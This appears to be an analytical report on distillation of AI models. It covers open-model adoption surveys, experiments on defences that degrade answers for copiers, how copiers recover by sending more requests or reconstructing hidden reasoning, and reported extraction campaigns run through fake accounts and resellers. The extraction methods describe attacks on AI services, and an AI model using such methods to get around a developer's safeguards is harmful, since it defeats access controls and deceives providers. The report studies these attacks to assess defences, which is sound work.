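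McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* reports more favourable views of open models. The consulting firm, with the Mozilla Foundation and another charity, surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries around the start of 2025. Of these, 63% said their organisation used an open-source AI model, and 76% expected it to use more open-source AI over the next several years. 60% considered open-source AI cheaper to implement, and 46% cheaper to maintain. But 48% said closed tools deliver value sooner, and 62% worried about the cybersecurity of open ones.

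### Why the surveys disagree

Most of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each organisation counted.

| Source and date | What it counted | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|
| SlashData and Mozilla, May 2026 | Developers who use them at all | 79% |
| McKinsey, early 2025 | Respondents whose organisations use them at all | 63% |
| SlashData and Mozilla, May 2026 | Developers who run them in production | About 40% |
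| Databricks, November 2026 | Tokens sent to models that Databricks hosts | 31% |
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Tokens that US enterprises use | 19% |
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Money that US enterprises spend on models | 4% |

A survey of users counts someone who tried an open-weight model once the same as someone who runs a whole business on it. Counts of suppliers have the same problem. Databricks found that the share of companies using a single model provider fell from 64% in July 2026 to 28% in early November. Le Monde Informatique points out that this measure includes every provider a company has used since July 20, even for a single test, so a company counted as using several providers stays in that group even if it returns to using one.

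Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, used payment records from the finance company Ramp and found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The median firm spends about $16 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1% of spenders is about $10,200. Even if every small firm switched to open-weight models, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep most of their revenue.

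Tully and colleagues said their market shares, including the 11% for open models, approximated spending. But in its 2026 report, Menlo treats 11% as the share of usage a year earlier and gives 6% as the share of spending. Reading the older figure as revenue would make open-weight models' earnings look almost twice as large as they were.

Menlo's 4% is also far below the quarter of spending that went to open-weight models on OpenRouter in November 2026, probably because marketplace customers are unusually willing to switch. A developer deciding whether to withhold its weights can best estimate the income at stake from spending, and can judge usefulness better from production use than from the number of people who have tried a model.

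### What closed developers offer instead

Closed developers can meet several of these needs without giving anyone a copy of the weights. With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, and the developer trains and runs a private version of its model. The customer needs no hardware of its own, but it can't move the tuned model to another host and may have to repeat the fine-tuning when the developer retires the underlying model.

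Firms can also use closed models inside cloud services that they already trust with their data. Databricks, for example, hosts Claude, GPT and Gemini alongside open-weight models. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads. Large cloud companies let customers choose the region where they process data, and a data centre in the right country may satisfy some of these rules.

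Mozilla notes that closed vendors' contracts include as standard an outside audit of their security controls, terms that comply with the US law on health records, and a promise not to retain customers' data. A firm that runs its own copy of a model keeps its data to itself but has to secure the system and prove to auditors that it has. This helps explain why developers name privacy both as a leading reason to choose open models and as part of one of the most common obstacles to using them.

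Even if a developer promises not to retain data, the customer still has to send it to somebody else's computers, unless the developer will put encrypted weights on the customer's machines. Customers also can't use an API without a network connection, and a contract can't change that. A vendor can promise to keep an old version available, but a government order can override the promise, as one would have done in June 2026. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, also lists the ability to audit and modify a model among the reasons for adopting open models. Closed developers can give selected auditors access, but customers without that access have to take the auditors' word for what they find.

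The freedom to change hosts may be worth less than it seems, since firms don't often use it. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11% of respondents had switched vendors in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor. Most developers who use open models also use closed ones. In the Mozilla survey, 50% of developers used both and 29% used only open models. A company that withholds its weights may therefore lose some work from developers who use both but keep them as customers. It is least likely to win those who use only open models, though a lower price might attract some of them.

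## Experiments on stopping copying through a model's answers

Withholding weights doesn't prevent distillation, because a closed developer still has to send out the answers that copiers train on. A single request from a copier looks like any other request. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) describes copying jobs of a few thousand requests that cost tens of dollars.

Researchers have tested five main ways to make a model's answers less useful as training material while keeping them useful to customers.

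| Defence | What the developer does | What an honest user may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording answers | Has a second model paraphrase each answer | Precision, especially in code |
| Planting errors | Replaces some correct answers with plausible wrong ones | Correct answers |
| Hiding reasoning | Removes or summarises the model's working | The chance to check how the model got its answer |
| Shortening answers | Cuts answers off at a set length | The end of long answers |
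| Altering sampling | Changes how the model picks each token | Accuracy, readability or speed, depending on the method |

In these experiments, a researcher takes a strong model, called the teacher, applies a defence to its answers, and trains a weaker model, called the student, on the resulting answers. The defence works if the student does badly while the teacher's answers stay good.

### What DistillGuard measured

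In March 2026, Jiang tested nine versions of the first four defences. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion weights, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is half that size. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts (3,000 maths problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests). Jiang applied every defence to the same stored answers, so chance variation in the teacher's answers could not affect the comparison.

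Jiang then gave the students 500 competition maths problems, 164 programming problems and 80 conversations, which an AI judge scored from 1 to 10. Two measures summarise the results:

share of quality the copy keeps = student's score with the defence ÷ student's score without it

share honest users lose = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence ÷ teacher's score without it)

A good defence makes the first number small and keeps the second near zero. The last two columns of the table show the average of each measure over the three tests.

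| Defence | Student's maths score | Student's code score | Student's conversation score | Quality the copy keeps | Quality users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 100% | 0% |
| Light rewording | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 99% | 3% |
| Medium rewording | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 98% | 3% |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 101% | 7% |
| Errors in 5% of answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 98% | 2% |
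| Errors in 15% of answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 96% | 5% |
| Errors in 30% of answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 98% | 10% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 81% | 31% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 99% | 5% |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 99% | 1% |

Removing reasoning was the only defence that lowered any of the student's scores by more than 7%. Some of the other defences made the teacher's answers worse for users without visibly hindering the student. Heavy rewording lowered the teacher's code score by 12%, because the paraphrasing model introduced bugs. Planting errors in 30% of answers lowered the teacher's maths accuracy by 24% and the student's by only 2%.

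Removing reasoning had its largest effects in maths:

copy keeps 31.4 ÷ 67.8 ≈ 46%

users lose 1 − (12.6 ÷ 78.4) ≈ 84%

It did not lower the student's code score. Jiang suggests that a program already contains the steps of the solution, so a student can learn from the code without an explanation.

### Where the 84% loss comes from

The teacher's maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which is strange because the teacher wrote out each solution in full before the defence removed anything. It had already solved 78.4% of the problems by then, and deleting the working from a correct solution does not make the result wrong.

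Jiang attributes the fall to the loss of the reasoning but does not explain how it happened. Jiang's software looked for the final result in each maths answer by searching for markers such as "the answer is", a boxed expression or an equals sign. A worked solution contains many equals signs, so the software may often have kept an intermediate result, or a fragment that the scoring program could not recognise. If so, most of the 84% comes from faulty extraction or scoring, and users would lose less than that if the reasoning were hidden properly.

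The same software prepared the student's training data, so the student may have trained on many wrong or garbled results. This could partly explain its own fall to 31.4%. Jiang's explanation, that a student trained on bare answers learns to skip the working, is also plausible. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The 84% doesn't apply to the leading commercial services. Jiang switched off the teacher's separate reasoning mode, so the defence cut working that was part of the answer itself. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their models reason in hidden text, then return a summary of that text with the unaltered final answer. Their customers lose only detail that might have helped them spot a mistake, and DistillGuard does not measure that loss.

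A further problem affects the whole of Jiang's table. The student scored 68.4% in maths before it had copied anything and 67.8% after training on undefended answers. Its code score fell from 94.5% to 91.5%. Copying taught it nothing measurable in either subject, so there was no gain for a defence to prevent. A more informative measure would be

share of the gain the copy keeps = (score with the defence − score before copying) ÷ (score without the defence − score before copying)

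Undefended copying raised only the student's conversation score, from 8.04 to 8.20. Planting errors worked by this measure, because the student then scored below 8.04 at all three levels. But the gain from undefended copying was only 0.16 points on 80 conversations, and the judge was the same small model the student started from. Jiang's results are therefore better evidence of how much users lose from some defences than of whether those defences stop copying.

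### Changing how the model picks tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A developer can shift the probabilities so that a student, meaning another model trained on the text, learns less from it.

Researchers have tested antidistillation sampling more than any other method. It uses a small model as a stand-in for the student, the model that a copier trains on the answers. It estimates which tokens would most harm the student's training and makes those tokens more likely. The developer chooses how strongly to do this, and doing it too strongly ruins the answers. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) applied the method to Google's Gemma 3 12B and found that 10% of the answers got stuck in loops and 19% had no final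 result.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, propose a cheaper method that blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a small model:

new probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1 − γ) × (small model's probability)^γ

Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%, while the small model gives each 50%. With γ at 0.65, the right token's probability falls to about 68%. The method reduces the teacher's advantage in accuracy over the small model, which is also what customers are paying for.

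Allouah and colleagues tested both methods on school maths problems, with a 7-billion-weight teacher and a 3-billion-weight student. Without a defence, the teacher scored 87% and the student 57%. Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by 5 points and the student's by 23 when the copier treated all the collected answers alike. When the copier gave more weight to the most instructive answers, the student's score fell by only 5 points. The blending method lowered the teacher's score by 6 points and the student's by 18 with the simple copier, or 7 with the more selective one. With the selective copier, both methods lowered the teacher's accuracy for users about as much as they lowered the student's.

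The trade-off was somewhat better on harder competition problems, where antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by less than 1 point and the score of the selective copier's student by about 2. The student scored only 15% on those problems even without a defence, so its score had little room to fall. On the school problems, antidistillation sampling also nearly tripled the time the teacher needed to write its answers, and blending raised it by 64%. Jiang's measures do not include this extra time, which customers would notice as slower answers or higher prices.

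#### How to judge a defence

The result for the selective copier raises the question of how capable researchers should assume a copier is. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies how many requests the copier can send, how many different questions it has, and which features the developer's API offers.

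Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on 5,231 school maths questions. Under the conditions of the original evaluation, the method lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. When they allowed twice as many requests as questions and did a simple clean-up of the collected answers, the student's accuracy recovered almost completely at the three mildest of the method's five settings. With still more requests and an API that let customers supply the start of the model's answer, it did so at all five.

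Some developers still offer that feature, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Many developers have also stopped returning token probabilities, because copiers could learn from them. Honest customers who relied on these features have lost them too, and accuracy scores do not measure that loss.

Libon and colleagues suggest a way to decide how many requests to allow a copier. If a defence makes answers worse, honest users have to ask again, and the copier should be able to do the same:

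copier's requests = number of questions × average attempts an honest user needs to get a right answer

If honest users need 1.25 attempts on average, a copier with 5,231 questions gets about 6,540 requests. A stronger defence makes honest users try more often, which raises the copier's request allowance. At the stronger settings, this allowance was enough for the student model to recover almost completely. A developer may therefore gain little by strengthening such a defence.

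This argument works best where people can tell right answers from wrong ones. The copier in the experiment could check its results because school maths questions can be marked with an answer key. Honest users and copiers would both find it harder to decide when to ask again if they wanted legal advice or an essay.

### Copiers who keep training

The experiments so far measured the student right after it trained on the teacher's answers. A company building a competitive model would probably continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for correct solutions. Javaheri and colleagues added this stage and measured the students before and after it. The table gives average scores on three maths tests for a small Qwen student and a larger Llama student, with antidistillation sampling as the defence.

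| What the student trained on first | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copied answers | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended answers | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Defended answers, teacher 10% worse | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Defended answers, teacher 30% worse | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Defended answers, teacher 86% worse | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

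Javaheri and colleagues conclude from the Qwen results that a defence can look effective and then fail. The two milder settings hurt the student at first, but the damage disappeared after reinforcement learning. By then, however, a Qwen student that had never copied reached 40.3%, almost the same as the 40.6% of one trained on undefended answers. As in DistillGuard, copying gave almost no benefit for the defence to prevent.

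Copying raised the Llama student's score after reinforcement learning by 3.6 points, but the defence eliminated that gain. Even at the milder setting, the student scored 2 points lower than one that had never copied. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the method can sometimes work, though they suspect that the student may just have had a worse teacher. They also point out that the teacher had to lose at least 10% of its accuracy before the student's performance dropped noticeably, which they think is too much for a commercial product.

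Their evidence against reasoning summaries as a way to stop copying is stronger. They collected summaries and final answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, used a weak model to reconstruct approximate reasoning from them, and trained a small Llama student on the result. After reinforcement learning, the student did about as well on the harder maths tests as one trained on the two models' full hidden reasoning. On easier problems, the student trained on GPT-5 mini's summaries did somewhat worse.

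Javaheri and colleagues infer that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough for someone to reconstruct approximate reasoning. Summaries can still keep passwords in the reasoning from leaking, and they make copiers do extra processing. But customers can't see the model's full reasoning, and in these tests summaries gave the developer little protection against copying.

### Defences that spare honest users

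One way to protect customers is to alter answers only for suspected copiers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay do this by changing the style of the answers. They had Gemma 3 12B answer 200 questions plainly and again in each of four styles, such as dense jargon or an irrelevant digression before the solution. For each style, they calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity. When a flagged user sends a request, the software adds one of these differences while the model is writing:

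new activity = old activity + strength × size of old activity × style direction

When asked how much a babysitter paid $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes, the altered model might write about geological time before answering $10. The final answer is usually still correct, so whoever is copying the model may not notice the change.

On the two maths tests, this method lowered the scores of four student models by about 6% to 12%. It added almost no time per token, but longer answers raised the total time by 18% in one test. Producing 7,473 answers took a little over two hours, including preparation. Antidistillation sampling, which does not run on the same fast software, took almost 25 hours.

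Ngo and Chattopadhyay claim only that their method is a "low-cost deterrent". The method's effect was much smaller on multiple-choice tests. A capable model could rewrite the altered answers into good training material, and students then learned more from some styles than they had before. The damage became clear only when the method altered at least 75% of the copier's answers. With half of them altered, the student did about as well as it would have with no defence.

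The method therefore needs a detector that catches most of a copier's requests, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume but don't build. Such a detector would also flag some honest users. As an invented example, suppose 100 of a developer's 100,000 customers are copiers, and a detector flags 99% of copiers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 copiers and 999 honest customers, who would then get answers with digressions and jargon. So although the method needs little computing, it could do a lot of harm by wrongly flagging customers.

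*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require identifying copiers. The method changes how the software chooses the random numbers it uses to draw tokens. Normally, every request gets fresh random numbers, so a copier who sends similar questions from 50 accounts gets 50 varied answers. The method instead chooses the numbers based on the question's topic and how many times that account has asked about it. All accounts therefore share one set of random numbers for their first question on a topic, another set for their second, and so on.

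A customer with one account gets answers with exactly the same probabilities as before. A copier with many accounts gets near-repeats, which are worth less as training data. In the simplest version of the theory, every account receives the same sequence of answers, so the bound on the student's error shrinks with

1 ÷ √(requests per account) instead of 1 ÷ √(accounts × requests per account)

For a copier with 50 accounts, the bound is about 7 times (√50) as large. The practical version has a weaker effect because queries from different accounts cover different topics.

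Diao and colleagues simulated the method with Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger teacher than the other experiments used. Their student model had a lot to learn from this teacher, unlike the student in Jiang's experiment.

| Test and student | Before copying | After ordinary copying | After copying with the defence | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
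| School maths, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| Competition maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| Competition maths, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The copies lost between a fifth and just under half of what they would have gained. This range is based on the scores in the paper's table. The paper's text describes a larger effect on school maths than those scores support.

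The method does little against someone who copies a model's abilities across many subjects, because their questions cover too many topics to overlap much. A copier who worked out how the developer grouped questions could also avoid some of the repetition. The defence would also affect some honest users, such as academics who run large evaluations from many accounts. Diao and colleagues recommend giving them separate access without the defence.

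### Whether users must lose as much as copiers

Jiang concludes that developers face a fundamental trade-off between protection and usefulness. Javaheri and colleagues explain why with an example. A researcher might ask a model to prove a theorem, and a copier might ask for the same proof to train another model. Leaving out steps makes the proof worse for both.

The table applies Jiang's two measures to maths results from several of the experiments. The last column covers the selective copier in Allouah and colleagues' tests and reinforcement learning in the tests by Javaheri and colleagues.

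| Experiment | Quality users lose | Quality a simple copy keeps | Quality a better-resourced copy keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, errors in 30% of answers | 24% | 98% | not tested |
| Allouah and colleagues, antidistillation sampling | 6% | 60% | 91% |
| Allouah and colleagues, blending | 6% | 69% | 87% |
| Javaheri and colleagues, milder setting, Llama student | 10% | 92% | 80% |
| Diao and colleagues, shared random numbers, Llama student | 0% with one account | 85% | not tested |

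Stronger protection against copying doesn't always mean more harm to users. Planted errors harmed users a great deal and gave almost no protection, while shared random numbers gave some protection without harming customers who had one account. The proof example holds for any single answer, but a customer wants one good proof, while a copier wants thousands of varied ones. A developer can exploit that difference without making any individual answer worse. So far, though, the defences that spare users have given only partial protection.

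Competition also limits how much a developer can alter its model's answers to prevent copying. Javaheri and colleagues expect customers to prefer a better model with weaker protection over a well-protected one that is harder to use. With rivals only a few months behind, a developer that gave up 10% of its model's accuracy to stop copying could lose more customers than copying would have taken from it. The defences that Libon and colleagues found in commercial use are milder. OpenAI and Anthropic summarise their models' reasoning, and leaked source code showed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could add fake tool descriptions to some requests.

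Laboratory copying is also much smaller in scale than commercial copying. Kimi K3 has 200 times as many weights as Jiang's teacher, and Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese developers involve 1,600 times as many exchanges as Jiang had prompts. Jiang argues that a defence that fails against the simplest copier will also fail against better ones. That is reasonable if copying without the defence teaches the student something, but in Jiang's maths and code tests it did not. A defence's success in the laboratory is harder to extend to commercial practice, because a large company can send more requests, clean up the answers and train for longer. Diao and colleagues used the most realistic teacher, but their students had only 7 or 8 billion weights and did no reinforcement learning afterwards.

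The language experiments also rely mainly on maths and short programs, where a computer can check the results. Customers increasingly pay for long agent tasks, which produce many intermediate outputs. Javaheri and colleagues expect those outputs to give copiers plenty to learn from even when the developer hides the reasoning, but they have not tested this. Users need to see many of these outputs to follow what an agent is doing, so hiding them would probably be worse for customers than hiding the working of a maths problem.

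## Reported copying campaigns and blocks on access

Most public knowledge of distillation outside laboratory experiments comes from developers who say that rivals copied their models. These developers hold the records of who sent which requests. They also want governments to act against the copiers, so they have a reason to stress how serious the copying is.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. To identify the senders, Anthropic compared internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services. The accounts linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used their request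 data to trace them to particular researchers. The data from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. In a February memo quoted by TechInformed, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting its model's reasoning, but did not name the copier, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS.

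In a letter to two US senators dated June 10, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them. The table includes the count from the June letter, and the daily averages are calculated from the other two columns.

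| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (June letter) | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

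The two periods for Alibaba overlap. If both counts are complete, Alibaba sent at least 122 million exchanges in the 56 days after June 5, more than three times its earlier daily rate. But Anthropic may instead have found accounts it had missed before.

The other two developers were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to Claude and to OpenAI's models. Anthropic believes MiniMax did this to collect customers' conversations.

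Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests over ten days and kept some of the exchanges for training. If so, some customers who thought they were judging Kimi were judging Claude. Some requests also contained passwords or other confidential data, which reached a company the customer had not chosen. A firm that runs its own copy of Kimi avoids this risk.

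### Replies to the accusations

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. The Chinese government replied in September, after three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of copying. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

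Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate, but objects to developers doing it secretly, on a large scale and without permission. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), argues that the term "distillation attack" lumps together breaking a contract, opening fake accounts and secretly forwarding users' requests. It also suggests that Anthropic may want US law to forbid any training on another model's answers. How a developer gets the answers matters for blame, but less for competition, because a rival that bought Claude's answers openly and broke only the terms of service would get the same training data as one that used stolen credit cards.

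Other critics pointed to Anthropic's own conduct. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes a sceptical reaction online and notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, called the accusation against Alibaba a "kick away the ladder" tactic.

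### How much copying helps a rival

The number of exchanges a developer had with a model may have little to do with how much its own model improved. Exchanges can serve different purposes. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

The volumes are large enough to matter, though. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. That is roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. At Lambert's rate, even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come close:

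150,000 × 9,400 ≈ 1.4 billion tokens

150,000 × 25,000 ≈ 3.8 billion tokens

Epoch estimates that distillation can make up for a severalfold gap in computing power, but calls the evidence patchy. Some of it comes from DeepSeek's own experiments training smaller Qwen models on R1's answers. A model with 32 billion weights scored 94% on a maths test and 62% on doctoral-level science questions, compared with R1's 97% and 72%. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 84% in maths but only 34% in science. A maths score can therefore make a copy look much closer to the original than it is.

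Epoch also looked at Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed similar-sized rivals after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on distillation's effect. Epoch adds that models usually need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

None of this evidence shows how many months a developer would be delayed by losing access to Claude's answers. The developer might have paid experts to write training material or used an open model's answers instead, so the delay would depend on how well those substitutes worked. CNAS points out that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also lack the model and the data needed to run the test.

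Benchmark scores can't settle the matter either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another American think tank, reports that the gap between the best US and Chinese models on Epoch's index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. If Chinese companies were copying throughout 2025, as the US government alleges, copying didn't stop the gap from growing, though the gap might have grown more without it. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering advances and warns that the scores cannot separate their effect from that of distillation.

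Chan described some of these advances in testimony to a House committee in April 2026. DeepSeek invented a method that reduces the computing power and memory a model needs, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot developed a design that handles up to a million tokens of text much more cheaply than usual. The companies could not simply have learned these techniques from Claude's answers, because a model's answers reveal little about its internal design. Such advances probably explain the low prices of Chinese models better than distillation does. Distillation more plausibly explains particular skills that the alleged copiers targeted, such as coding and using software tools.

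The US government takes a much stronger position in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI that calls distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of the companies' effort but not of what the campaigns achieved.

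Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August. The agencies may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models. They also report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 became public in June 2026 and was offline for about 20 days, so Moonshot had less than four weeks of ordinary access before it announced Kimi K3 on July 16. That was enough time to influence the last stages of training, but hardly the earlier ones. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of the requests that Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period went to the older Opus models.

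CNAS argues that the accused companies are skilled and face fierce competition, so it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for them to invest so much in copying if it were not worthwhile. This is persuasive evidence that they expect some benefit. But access to Claude through Chinese resellers is cheap, so even a modest benefit could justify the expense.

### What blocks cost honest customers

#### Country and ownership bans

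Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on use in China to companies whose majority owners are from China or similar countries, including those companies' overseas operations. The stated purpose was to keep the technology from military and intelligence users, so the ban was not mainly a measure against copying. But a Chinese-owned company in Singapore that wants help with its accounts loses access just as it would under a ban meant to prevent copying.

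Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". In a February 2026 statement quoted by NDTV, chief executive Dario Amodei spoke of forgoing "several hundred million dollars in revenue". Neither quotation includes a time period. The figures are higher than the lost profit, because Anthropic also saved the cost of running Claude for those customers, but they leave out any help to rivals, who can sell to the customers that Anthropic turned away.

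#### Identity checks

Anthropic can require users to prove their identity if it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because copiers often exploited these programmes. Honest students and founders therefore face extra checks too. Those who don't want to hand over identity documents may choose another supplier or run an open-weight model on their own machine. Anthropic has disclosed how many fraudulent accounts it found, but its two reports on distillation don't include a figure for honest users whom the checks delayed or excluded.

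#### Pattern detection

Developers also use software to detect signs of copying, such as thousands of near-identical prompts from linked accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. That is far too many for a person to type, but a company's automated agents could easily send as many. The US advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use all of their allowance, but a start-up with a large first project would look much the same.

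Resellers make false alarms harder to avoid because they mix copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Resellers also use the same cloud servers as legitimate businesses, according to CNAS. Better detection can also conflict with privacy. For example, Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it won't share their requests or the models' answers with the models' developers, so Anthropic may not see a copying campaign that runs through Amazon.

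The advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. In laboratory tests, altered answers have provided only partial protection. Customers wrongly suspected of copying would also pay full price for worse answers and, unlike customers who are banned, would not know that anything was wrong.

#### Shared warnings

A copier can spread its requests among several companies so that none of them sees the whole campaign. Developers therefore exchange warnings, partly through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. According to CNAS, uncertainty about competition and privacy law slows these exchanges. CNAS proposes a shared database of coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, which would let companies spot matches without showing each other what customers wrote.

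Developers lose few sales by sharing warnings, but a false warning could do more harm if several of them acted on it. An honest firm could then lose access to most of the leading closed models at once, though it could still use an open-weight model.

### Whether blocking works

Uren (2026) argues in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, that blocks short of a total ban will fail. The argument starts with the Chinese professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who want Claude, and the industry that supplies it to them. Resellers register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers and make fake identity documents. If a check requires a real person, agents travel to poorer countries and recruit one.

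These resellers charge as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price. They use up free trial credits, split one subscription among several customers, and sell records of customers' conversations to model developers. Training data is therefore a by-product of a business that would exist without it. Uren thinks the trade is so profitable that the resellers will find a way around each new obstacle.

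Anthropic's reports support much of this. When it banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. CNAS found a reseller that lists the cost of bans among its ordinary business expenses. Anthropic's February report attributed a total of 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. In July, after Anthropic had strengthened its defences, DeepSeek's reported traffic exceeded that total every day. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but these counts show no evidence that the blocks have reduced copying.

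The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came close to the total ban that Uren thinks would work. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order. The order probably stopped the copying of those models, but only by cutting off every other customer.

The reply to Uren is that a block can be worthwhile even if determined copiers get through. CNAS recommends measures that raise the cost of copying, including sanctions on resellers and then, if necessary, on the Chinese developers. Delaying copiers has commercial value because a closed model earns the most before a cheaper rival matches it. In an invented example, a developer earns $500 million a month from its lead, so a block that extends the lead by two weeks is worth about $250 million. With one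 such release a year, that would roughly cover annual lost sales in the low hundreds of millions. If the developer released several such models a year and blocking extended its lead by two weeks each time, the benefit could be much larger.

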